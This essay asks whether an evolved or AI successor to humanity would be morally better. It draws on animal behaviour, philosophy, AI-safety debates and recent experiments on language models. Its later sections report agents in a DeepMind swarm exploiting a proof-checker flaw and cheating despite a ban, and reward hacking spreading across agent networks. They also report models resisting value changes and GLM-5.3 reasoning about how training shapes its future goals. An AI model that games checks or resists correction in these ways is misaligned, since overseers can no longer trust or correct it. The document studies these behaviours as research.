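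Darwin did not expect every conscience to resemble ours. He thought that if people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and he believed this instinct evolved because it benefits the hive. A bee that had both this instinct and a conscience might therefore feel guilty about letting her brother live.

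Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would want a milder way to limit population than killing her brothers. Darwin answered that many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls, so human intelligence did not guarantee mildness. Most societies have since come to condemn infanticide, which supports Sidgwick's view. But the people who changed their minds already loved children. If a bee felt nothing for her brothers, it is hard to see how anyone could persuade her to spare them.

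The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would collapse if people generally accepted Darwin's theory. This seems unlikely, since parents who know that natural selection made them love their children still love them. It is harder to say whether the theory should make people less confident that their values are correct.

### Violence and care among animals

An evolved successor would be more likely to descend from animals like crows or monkeys than from bees. Chimpanzees are a discouraging example. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes a killing in the dry, open country of western Tanzania, which is similar to where early human ancestors lived, and notes that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates. Chimpanzees also kill infants in their own communities and in others.

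At Ngogo in Uganda, a community of chimpanzees split in two, and members of one group began killing members of the other. Hindustan Times' *Animals in combat mode* (2026) puts the known toll by April at seven adult males and 17 infants. Many people have compared the killings to human conflict, but the primatologist John Mitani, who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, interprets them differently, according to Dunn (2026), in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*

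Ngogo was unusually violent even in older records. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports 1.38 killings of outsiders a year there, compared with 0.8 for a community in Gabon and less at every other long-term research site. Killings are generally more common where chimpanzees live close together and groups have many adult males. But *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast rarely killed their neighbours even when their population was denser. How violent chimpanzees are therefore depends partly on where and how they live.

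Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and bonobos from different groups often spend long periods together. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a deadly meeting between groups, but reports that there had been no clear evidence of bonobos killing outsiders or infants. However, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* analysed 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Males were more aggressive than females, but mainly among chimpanzees.

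Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in how readily they kill their neighbours, although they shared an ancestor within about the last two million years, so this trait can change quickly by evolutionary standards. If another technological species took 7 million or 30 million years to evolve, we could infer little about how it would treat outsiders from the behaviour of its present-day ancestors.

Animals also look after each other. Darwin collected reports of crows feeding blind companions, and of a baboon that walked back past a pack of dogs to rescue a young one. He also knew of herds that drove out wounded members or gored them to death. Many of these reports are second-hand, but his explanation is plausible. Communities with more sympathetic members raise more young, so natural selection favours sympathy, but mainly towards members of the same community. The same loyalty could also lead an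 animal to join attacks on neighbouring communities.

This animal behaviour is not yet ethics. A chimpanzee that kills an infant has probably never asked whether it should, whereas a person who kills one usually knows that others think it is wrong. But animal behaviour gives some idea of the feelings a more intelligent descendant would have when it began to ask such questions. A social species would probably care about its companions, but its concern for strangers is much harder to predict.

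### The human record

Humans have sometimes greatly widened the range of people they care about. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and nearly two million of them died at sea. Slavery had been legal in much of the world for thousands of years. In 1833 Britain passed a law to end it in most of its empire. The United States abolished it in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021, but hardly anyone now defends the practice in public.

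Over the same period, people have made far more animals suffer. They now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, and most of those live in crowded factory farms. Many countries have passed laws against animal cruelty, but these laws usually permit standard farming methods.

How these two records compare depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters. Enslaved people, unlike chickens, could also escape, revolt and publish accounts of their lives, and their resistance did a great deal to bring about abolition. Human moral progress may therefore depend partly on victims who can make themselves heard. That would be bad for wild animals, and for digital minds whose owners could train them not to complain.

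Dale and Saad (2024) conclude in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. That seems too pessimistic, because many people also want their own values to improve. But the argument is a fair warning against assuming a human future would be good.

### Whether a new species is as likely to be better as worse

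Tonn assumed that a new species was as likely to be better than humans at outlasting the Earth as it was to be worse. The same assumption might seem reasonable for ethics. If humans and their successor are both random draws from all the intelligent species that could evolve, and a single scale measures how good each one is, then each is equally likely to score higher.

This only holds if we know nothing about where humans rank. If humans were better than 70 per cent of such species, a new one would have only a 30 per cent chance of being better than humans. We have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with, but the cause of our extinction might be a clue. If we destroyed ourselves in a war, that would be some evidence that we were worse than average, whereas extinction by an asteroid would not be evidence about our ethics.

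Even odds also don't mean the two futures have equal expected value. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a worse species would create one worth 0.1, and a better species one worth 1.5. The average for a new species is then 0.8, so humans are preferable. If the better species created one worth 3, the average would rise to 1.55 and the new species would be preferable.

The assumption is least convincing when ethics are judged by human values, because humans would then have an advantage, just as Darwin's bees would if judged by devotion to the hive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that the breadth of human concern may depend on an unusual history. In his account, our ancestors needed allies outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour would bring in return, and evolved too recently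 for natural selection to narrow their generosity again. He guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker.

Nobody can test this account on a second civilisation, and the descendants of crows or monkeys would share much more with us than aliens would. Even so, the account is a reason to think that an evolved successor is more likely to be worse than better by human standards. If the standard doesn't depend on human values, even odds are still a reasonable guess.

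### Whether intelligence would make an AI good

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. His example is the paperclip maximiser, which could understand people far better than any human does and still want only paperclips.

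Opponents of the thesis think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, as Sidgwick hoped a superior bee would. The philosopher Leonard Dung answers two arguments for this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI better than humans at all other reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and so could see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile aim. Peter Railton draws on evidence from psychology, including studies of psychopaths, to suggest that learning what matters morally and learning about the world in general may depend on each other. If so, an AI could not easily become brilliant without also becoming sensitive to moral reasons.

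Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers ever published and still have no wish to act on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already has. By that standard, giving up the goal would be a mistake, because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

But humans do change their deepest aims. Dung suggests that an AI's goals may be more like basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up. This is only partly convincing, because a hunger striker still wants food but lets a moral belief overrule the desire. Dung also replies that human and artificial minds may differ, since developers can set an AI's goals separately from its ability to reason.

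Olle Häggström described an argument that a superintelligence would know what was right and want to do it. The argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths, an intelligent mind can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The third premise is called moral internalism.

These views are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in such questions, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because Dung notes that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

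He argues that the conclusion would offer no comfort even if all the premises were true, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead.

Dung also appeals to how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers define. Some game-playing systems have learned to travel in circles collecting points instead of finishing the game, because their developers rewarded the points. So a system can be very skilled at pursuing a worthless aim, at least in a game. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce an AI that handles a wide range of real problems.

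His replies show that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals, but they don't show how likely this is. Today's language models learn from human writing before developers train them with rewards, so they may pick up human concerns along with human knowledge. The orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent successor will be kind, but it doesn't mean that an AI's goals will be random.

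In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that no AI could have reliable ethics, because it would have no central nervous system. He says people know that cruelty is wrong partly because pain hurts them, while an AI would only calculate and could drop its principles as soon as the calculation changed. However, slave traders were cruel despite having nervous systems, and a person born unable to feel physical pain can still understand why torture is wrong. Feeling seems to help people care about others, but it doesn't guarantee it. If Stewart is right, his argument favours an evolved successor over an artificial one, since a species descended from crows, for example, would have a central nervous system.

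### Christiano's simulated civilisation

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to create a future at least 90 per cent as valuable as the one an aligned AI would create.

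He is wary of people who expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses to do because they think of it as humanity's child. He says AI might equally resemble a company and spread through the universe pursuing its own version of PepsiCo's profits. Developers could also make such an AI seem more human than humans, so that anyone who doubted it looked heartless.

He describes a plan, which he admits is insane, to show that some unaligned AIs might still be good successors. People would simulate the Earth on a computer, restarting the simulation until evolution produced a civilisation. Shortly before it reached our level, they would show its members the real world and give them control of it. The civilisation would already run on computers, so it could think very fast and would not depend on crops or a stable climate.

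If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and some would wake up in control of another. Christiano thinks this would be better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and might gain others. The simulators should therefore test whether the simulated people would do the same for somebody else, and give control only to those who would. If one civilisation in ten passed, finding one would take about ten times as much computing.

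The simulators also can't be sure that they aren't in a simulation themselves. If someone is testing them, their generosity might get them released. That gives even self-interested simulators a reason to be generous, although the strength of that reason depends on how well the test can detect a civilisation that is only pretending.

One reader objected that a civilisation chosen for its kindness would be aligned with us in every way except how it was made. This is a good point, but it supports Christiano's conclusion that a good successor doesn't need human ancestors or training in human preferences. A more serious moral problem with the plan is that each simulation might contain billions of years of animal suffering, and each restart might kill everyone in it.

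Christiano's argument is strongest for beings that come from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. That describes an evolved successor fairly well, but not an AI that a company trained to do its customers' work. He guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish might recover 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. He still preferred aligned AI because it would keep more options open.

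### Soares's ranking

Soares ranks four possible futures. He thinks humans with the help of an aligned superintelligence would do best, followed by humans without superintelligence, then a randomly chosen alien species with its own aligned superintelligence, and finally unaligned AI. He suspects each step down loses a large part of the value.

He is fairly optimistic about humans on their own. If they never built superintelligence and nobody else interfered, he puts the chance of a future he would call a utopia at roughly 82 per cent, and the chance of one worse than an empty universe at less than 2 per cent. These are guesses, and someone who gives more weight to factory farming could reasonably be much more pessimistic.

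He ranks aliens above unaligned AI because evolution would have shaped their values, as it shaped ours. Animals that raise young and live in groups may come to love their children and friends, even if they express it strangely. But developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks, which might produce goals that no human would recognise. He also expects few such systems to be conscious. If people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent of them would have experiences.

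Soares's ranking implies that an evolved successor would be preferable to an unaligned artificial one. He doubts that most advanced alien species would be conscious, but this doubt applies less to descendants of crows or monkeys, because crows and monkeys probably already have experiences. His low opinion of AI assumes that training will give it alien goals. Researchers can partly check this assumption by measuring how closely the values of current models resemble those of people.

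### Barnett's utilitarian challenge

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that unaligned AI might be no worse than humans by the standard of total utilitarianism. By that standard, the best future is the one with the most total well-being, whether or not it belongs to humans. AIs that enjoyed making paperclips could have good lives, just as a person can get pleasure from a luxury watch that does nobody else any good.

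He thinks that advanced AIs would quite probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may arise in many kinds of complex mind. This is weaker evidence about AI than about evolved successors, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to keep a body alive.

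Barnett also points out that few humans are utilitarians. Most people eat meat, want to preserve nature even though wild animals suffer there, and would prefer a small, rich population to a huge one living modestly. Unaligned AIs might lack some of these preferences and so create more well-being than humans would. He puts the chance that alignment work is harmful by utilitarian standards above 30 per cent, but he thinks the work is clearly valuable for people alive today.

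The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that most value would probably come from minds deliberately designed to have excellent lives, since these could contain far more happiness than minds built to do a job. The comparison therefore depends on who would choose to create such minds. He expects thoughtful humans to come closer to his own values as they reflect. If he had to hand over the future, he guesses that other humans would achieve between a fifth and a twentieth of what he hoped for, and unaligned AI between a twentieth and a hundredth. On those figures, a human future would be worth four or five times as much as the AI's.

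Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the point with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a random thousand of them, including his. An aligned AI that weights the human sets equally gives his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that draws its values at random from the full million gives his an expected weight of one in a million, so the aligned AI is a thousand times better by his standards.

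The result depends on how the unaligned AI gets its values. If it has a probability *q* of drawing them from the same thousand as humans, perhaps because it learned from human writing, his values get an expected weight of almost exactly *q*/1,000. If *q* is 0.8, the unaligned AI would be about 80 per cent as good as the aligned one.

Barnett replied that human values also change from one generation to the next. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and may have few supporters in another 500, so he argued that someone worried about unaligned AI should also worry about their grandchildren's values. Shah did worry about this somewhat, but he expected future humans to have much more in common with him than AI would. He also thought the capacity for pleasure, pain and empathy helped explain why some humans become utilitarians, and that AI might lack it.

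Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "unaligned". Barnett meant systems trained to be helpful that still wanted things of their own, as employees do. Shah was imagining something stranger, and said he might agree more with Barnett about the milder kind. The milder kind is also less likely to replace anyone. An AI that killed its makers to take control would have shown that it lacked at least one important human value.

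### Suffering under an indifferent successor

An artificial successor could be worse than an empty universe without hating anyone. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor warned in 2017 that an AI with no interest in suffering might create vast amounts of it as a side effect. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. An AI that needed billions of robots or smaller programs to do its work might find pain useful too. Humans evolved empathy while living among others whose help they needed, but an AI that controlled everything would have no such need.

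An AI successor could create suffering on an enormous scale. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10^38 minds. If an AI ran that many workers and one in a billion suffered, 10^29 minds would be suffering, more than a billion billion times the number of land animals people slaughter in a year. Even a small chance of such a future could outweigh a great deal of possible good.

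But an AI might not need workers that could suffer. One of Barnett's readers suggested that a clever mind can see that an action would be harmful without having to learn this through pain, though fear and stress might still be useful. Shah noted that an animal's brain has to learn and act at the same time, while developers usually train an AI before they use it. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that pleasure and pain evolved to meet some need like this, which animal brains have and AI doesn't.

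If Soares is right that few AIs would have experiences, an artificial successor would probably create little happiness or suffering. If Barnett is right that consciousness arises easily, it could create a great deal of both, and the balance would depend on whether anyone with power cared. People sometimes reform factory farming because they have some sympathy for animals, but an indifferent AI would have no such motive.

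A successor that shared only some human values might be worse than one that shared none. A paperclip maximiser might never create a mind that could suffer, whereas an AI that wanted to preserve the human species but did not care about its welfare might keep people alive in misery. Soares expects conscious aliens to account for many of the worst futures as well as many of the best, because they would be more likely to care about experiences. The same would apply to an evolved successor, which could breed other animals for food or labour as humans do.

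### Human values as the standard

Soares and Barnett would still disagree even if they could predict exactly what an AI would do. Soares judges the future by values he finds in humans, including kindness to aliens and digital minds, and denies that any better standard is "written in the stars". By that standard, a successor whose values differed greatly from ours would almost certainly do worse. Barnett judges the future by total well-being, and sees humans as one of many groups that might produce it, and not an especially dedicated one.

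Dale and Saad describe a challenge to anyone who treats human values as the standard. Suppose you learn that a pill made you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our values in a similar way, because it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was right. Humans would then have little more reason for trusting their love of their own kind than Darwin's bees would have for trusting their duty to kill their brothers.

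Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use this argument against selfishness but think it doesn't undermine concern for everyone's good. If they are right, a successor that didn't favour its own kind might be morally better than us. A more sweeping version would undermine all moral beliefs, including utilitarian ones, and leave no way to rank successors. Sharon Street concludes instead that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the creatures judging. On her view, the bees might be right about what bees should do, and there may be no neutral answer to whether their ethics are worse than ours.

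Greenblatt takes a position between Soares's and Barnett's. By "good" he means roughly what he would think good if he were much more intelligent and had reflected carefully. On this view, present human values are a first attempt, and humans might come to see factory farming as most people now see slavery. A successor might get closer to the right values than we have, but only if its reflection led to the same values as ours would. Greenblatt expects humans who reflect to agree a fair amount, while Barnett sees no reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same values.

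People who doubt their values can only reason further or listen to other minds, whereas someone who doubts a belief about baobabs can look in an atlas. They would also have to use some of those same values to decide which minds to trust.

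## Experiments on AI models: what they value and what they do unprompted

Soares rates unaligned AI poorly as a successor because he expects training to produce alien goals. In Shah's model, the result depends on how likely an AI is to have values within the human range. Researchers can't check either claim on a superintelligence, but they can test today's language models. Anything that replaced humanity would probably be a much later system, so these experiments are mainly evidence about the values and behavior that artificial successors would start with.

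### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 possible outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model had to answer "A" or "B" and could not decline. Because a model's answers vary, the experimenters usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

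They then looked for a scale that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much the model wavers about it. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(x) − *μ*(y)) / √(*σ*²(x) + *σ*²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance on the scale into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent and 2 gives 98 per cent.

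Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. If a model picks a horse over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, the horse must be 1 point above the kayak on the scale. If it picks the kayak over ten dollars 69 per cent of the time, the kayak must be half a point above the money. The horse is then 1.5 points above the money, so the model should pick it over the money 93 per cent of the time. If it does, one scale fits all three comparisons. If it usually picks the money over the horse, its preferences are circular and no scale can fit them.

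A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, on a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. More capable models also had more similar scales of value, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. The similarity counts a little against the idea that training produces random goals. But a consistent ranking need not be a good one, since a paperclip maximiser would also rank outcomes consistently.

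The scale also predicted some answers outside the A-or-B format, such as which painting a model would rescue from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option in more than 60 per cent of such questions. However, the museum answer is only a statement about what a model would do, and the model would have given up nothing by rescuing the painting.

### How models weighed lives

To compare how models value different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. When asked outright, the model may deny having these preferences. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing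 of other AIs above that of some humans.

The choices behind these ratios may have been less alarming than the ratios sound. If the curves for two countries have the same *a*, a ratio of ten to one means that the countries are 2.3 × *a* apart on the utility scale. With the variances from the horse example, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time if *a* were 1, but only 68 per cent of the time if *a* were 0.2. A model with an *a* of 0.2 hardly responds to the number of lives, and would choose to save two people rather than one only 56 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether a model has a strong bias between countries, or a weak bias and little sensitivity to the number of lives.

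The result about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is even harder to interpret. The comparison used quality-adjusted life years, a measure health economists devised for patients, and it isn't clear what a year in good health would be for a language model.

Larger models tended to rank outcomes lower if an AI gained power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, especially when the change would reverse a strong preference. A successor with these preferences would be gentler than Alexander's alien fleet, but it might still lock in its values.

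### Whether the preferences survive a change of wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their scales depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, and replaced the answer labels "A" and "B" with others. They also placed questions inside long records of software repairs. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, gave much the same rankings each time.

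However, a high correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes can hide unstable preferences between similar ones. A model will rank a cure for a disease above a kayak under almost any wording of the question. It could pass that test and still give different answers about whether to save someone in Japan or someone in China when the wording changes.

All these variations also forced the model to choose one of the options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models' stated preferences often shifted with small changes in format. In its case study of GPT-4o's choices between lives in different countries, much of the apparent bias disappeared once the model could give a neutral answer.

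Mazeika and colleagues had noticed a related problem. When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever order the outcomes were in. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They treated this as a way of expressing indifference and averaged over both orders, which turned it into a 50–50 split. That correction worked well, so GPT-4o's ranking of countries probably reflects some real leaning. But a leaning that appears only when a model must choose between two options is a poor guide to what it would do with a third, and a successor in charge of hospitals would usually have many options.

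### Conversations between two copies

A successor with excellent values might still do nothing about an approaching asteroid, because it lacks either the motivation or the ability to act. Researchers can separate the two more easily in a language model than in an elephant, because they can compare what the model does when left alone with what it does when given a task.

In 2025 Anthropic let copies of its Claude models talk to each other. The models received only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact, according to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the talk moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss"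 attractor, meaning an end state that the conversations repeatedly reached.

Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy of Claude returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive feelings. If he is right, the end state comes from a small bias magnified by repetition, and it doesn't show that Claude would seek bliss if it had anything else to do.

Newer models behave similarly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, to sort dialogues into six phases. It found that four models, made by Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached the spiritual or symbolic phases before the halfway point and stayed there. Other dialogues never reached those phases. These results therefore rely on the judgement of a model that was itself being studied.

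Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects, usually for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model drifted towards that model's characteristic way of talking, whatever the subject, even when they hadn't been assigned opposing sides. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The measurements capture wording better than aims, but if a successor were a society of different models, its culture might depend on which of them was hardest to influence.

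### Agents with tools and no task

Two models that can only talk cannot start a project, so *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six leading models as agents, meaning language models that run repeatedly and can use tools. Each agent had a permanent memory and could message a human operator. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, then ran it for ten cycles, feeding its notes from one cycle into the next. Each model had three runs, for a total of 18.

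In seven runs the agents set themselves projects. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented a variation on an algorithm inspired by them, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs. In four other runs the agents experimented on themselves. One agent, running on Gemini, predicted its next action, got it wrong and designed a better experiment. In the remaining seven runs the agents philosophised about their own nature.

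The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks these habits probably come from training data and design rather than self-awareness. The reflections are weak evidence of an inner life. When the six models rated the records of these runs on a ten-point scale of experience, the same record could score anywhere from 1 to 9.

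No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring about whether the agents seek power, but an agent with little ambition would behave the same way. Ten cycles were also too few for a large project, and the agents' tools only let them write notes and send messages. The instructions weren't neutral either, since they described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore.

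*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a larger experiment, found much less activity. It gave ten models access to realistic files from four public services, including a city dividing up a budget and a hospital planning its wards. The files contained gaps and pending decisions that an agent could have dealt with. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, prompts such as "Do what you want" left the agent free to choose what to do.

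| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| Wrote no file before the turns or time ran out | 80.3% |
| Read at least five files and stopped | 2.7% |
| Wrote only filler | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

The agents were rarely idle. In nearly every run they read the files and then read them again, spending more than a quarter of all turns on material they had already seen. In a typical run, the small model Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

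The agents produced something in 18.7 per cent of the open-ended runs, where useful work was available, and in 16 per cent of similar runs in an almost empty workspace, so the available work made little difference. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, which means lack of ability was not the main reason that most open-ended runs produced nothing. The share of runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90 per cent for Apertus 8B, but more than half of Apertus's runs yielded only filler.

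Most of these models were small or already old in 2026, and stronger ones may take more initiative. In a follow-up, Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then worked on one of the planted problems in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with about 3 per cent for nine other models. In 35 per cent of its runs, however, Sonnet wrote a file that contradicted the records. Even for Sonnet, this is evidence of initiative within a job someone had hinted at, and weaker evidence about whether it would have looked for one without the hint.

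*OpenLife* (2026) put agents in the open world, where they could meet other agents and respond to events. At first they were almost entirely reactive. They reacted to each other more as their numbers grew, but seldom started anything themselves. Part of the reason was their software's default instructions, which told them they had no independent goals and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. Having almost no way to earn money may also have limited what they started.

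In these experiments, some models reflected, some drifted, and a few began small projects, but none began anything on the scale of a space programme. This would be a serious defect in a successor that had to motivate itself. It might matter less if humans left standing instructions before they died out. An AI told to watch for dangerous asteroids could keep doing so for as long as its machines lasted. But nobody could write instructions for every danger of the next million years, so the AI would eventually need to notice problems that no human had mentioned.

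### Cheating and whistleblowing in a group

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five co-authors at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which tbreak summarises. They ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave each the persona of a mathematician, and asked them to prove 71 conjectures written in a formal language that a computer can check. The agents could message each other, post on a public board and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating.

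The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that the agents correctly solved 37 of the problems within an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The agent's false proofs went into the library, other agents copied the method, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems had false solutions.

Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 per cent refused at first but gave in. One that gave in reasoned that the threat of punishment must be a bluff, since other agents had cheated and nothing had happened to them. Each problem also closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents were losing their chances to answer. Sixty-two per cent of the agents never noticed the fraud.

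The other 24 per cent objected. They audited the library, warned their colleagues, organised a boycott or filed complaints, though nobody had asked them to. One agent confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it and reported it. The complaints went to an address that no human was monitoring during the run.

All 100 agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet small differences in persona and in what each agent happened to read were enough to produce both cheats and whistleblowers. Whether the model is honest therefore has no simple answer. The same pattern appeared in separate runs. Human institutions also contain both kinds of people, and they cope by having someone read the complaints. A society of AIs that replaced humanity would have to build such institutions for itself. The agents in this experiment had begun to do so, but too late to save any of the problems.

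The DeepMind study was observational. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a controlled test on 12 networks of 256 agents. The agents worked on a programming problem for five rounds, and each could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

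When agents saw a record of six honest colleagues failing, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those who saw no record. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so testing only that problem would have missed the cheating.

Studying one agent at a time may therefore miss a lot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents can lack the safe properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that no member has alone.

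### Models that think about later models

In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on the reasoning of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its answers, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this reasoning while reading records of routine tests that had not mentioned training or future models.

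Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted, much as a new employee might avoid setting a bad precedent. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, which had already led the model to think at length about what its tests would reward.

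OpenAI has since described such reasoning in one of its internal models during training. The model sometimes avoided a behaviour because training might reinforce it, and sometimes considered that risk and went ahead. It also asked its developers to exclude some of its outputs from training. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe later versions as their future selves.

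This is some evidence of concern for what happens after a single task, a concern the idle agents lacked. But occasional remarks in a model's reasoning fall far short of a lasting wish to look after future generations. The same concern would be dangerous in an AI with bad values, because it would give the AI a reason to resist correction, and people waiting to find out whether it was a good successor could reach the wrong conclusion.

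OpenAI reports that after long reinforcement learning, some models reasoned so elaborately about their circumstances that researchers couldn't tell whether the models believed they were being tested. One of the DeepMind agents guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether anyone would cheat. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes it has real power, and researchers can't safely check this by putting a model in charge of the world.

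### How easily training changes these traits

Even a perfect measurement of a model's preferences would describe only one version of that model, because training can quickly change those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had a large language model play Americans of different ages, jobs and incomes in a simulated citizens' assembly, and collected the assembly's votes on pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these questions, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

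The 73 per cent is well above the 50 or so that guessing would give, but it may overstate how human the model's values were to begin with. Another Llama model played the citizens, so part of the agreement could arise because the two models are related. The rise is more informative because it shows that this training was enough to move the model's stated preferences a long way. The direction of that change can be set by whoever chooses the examples.

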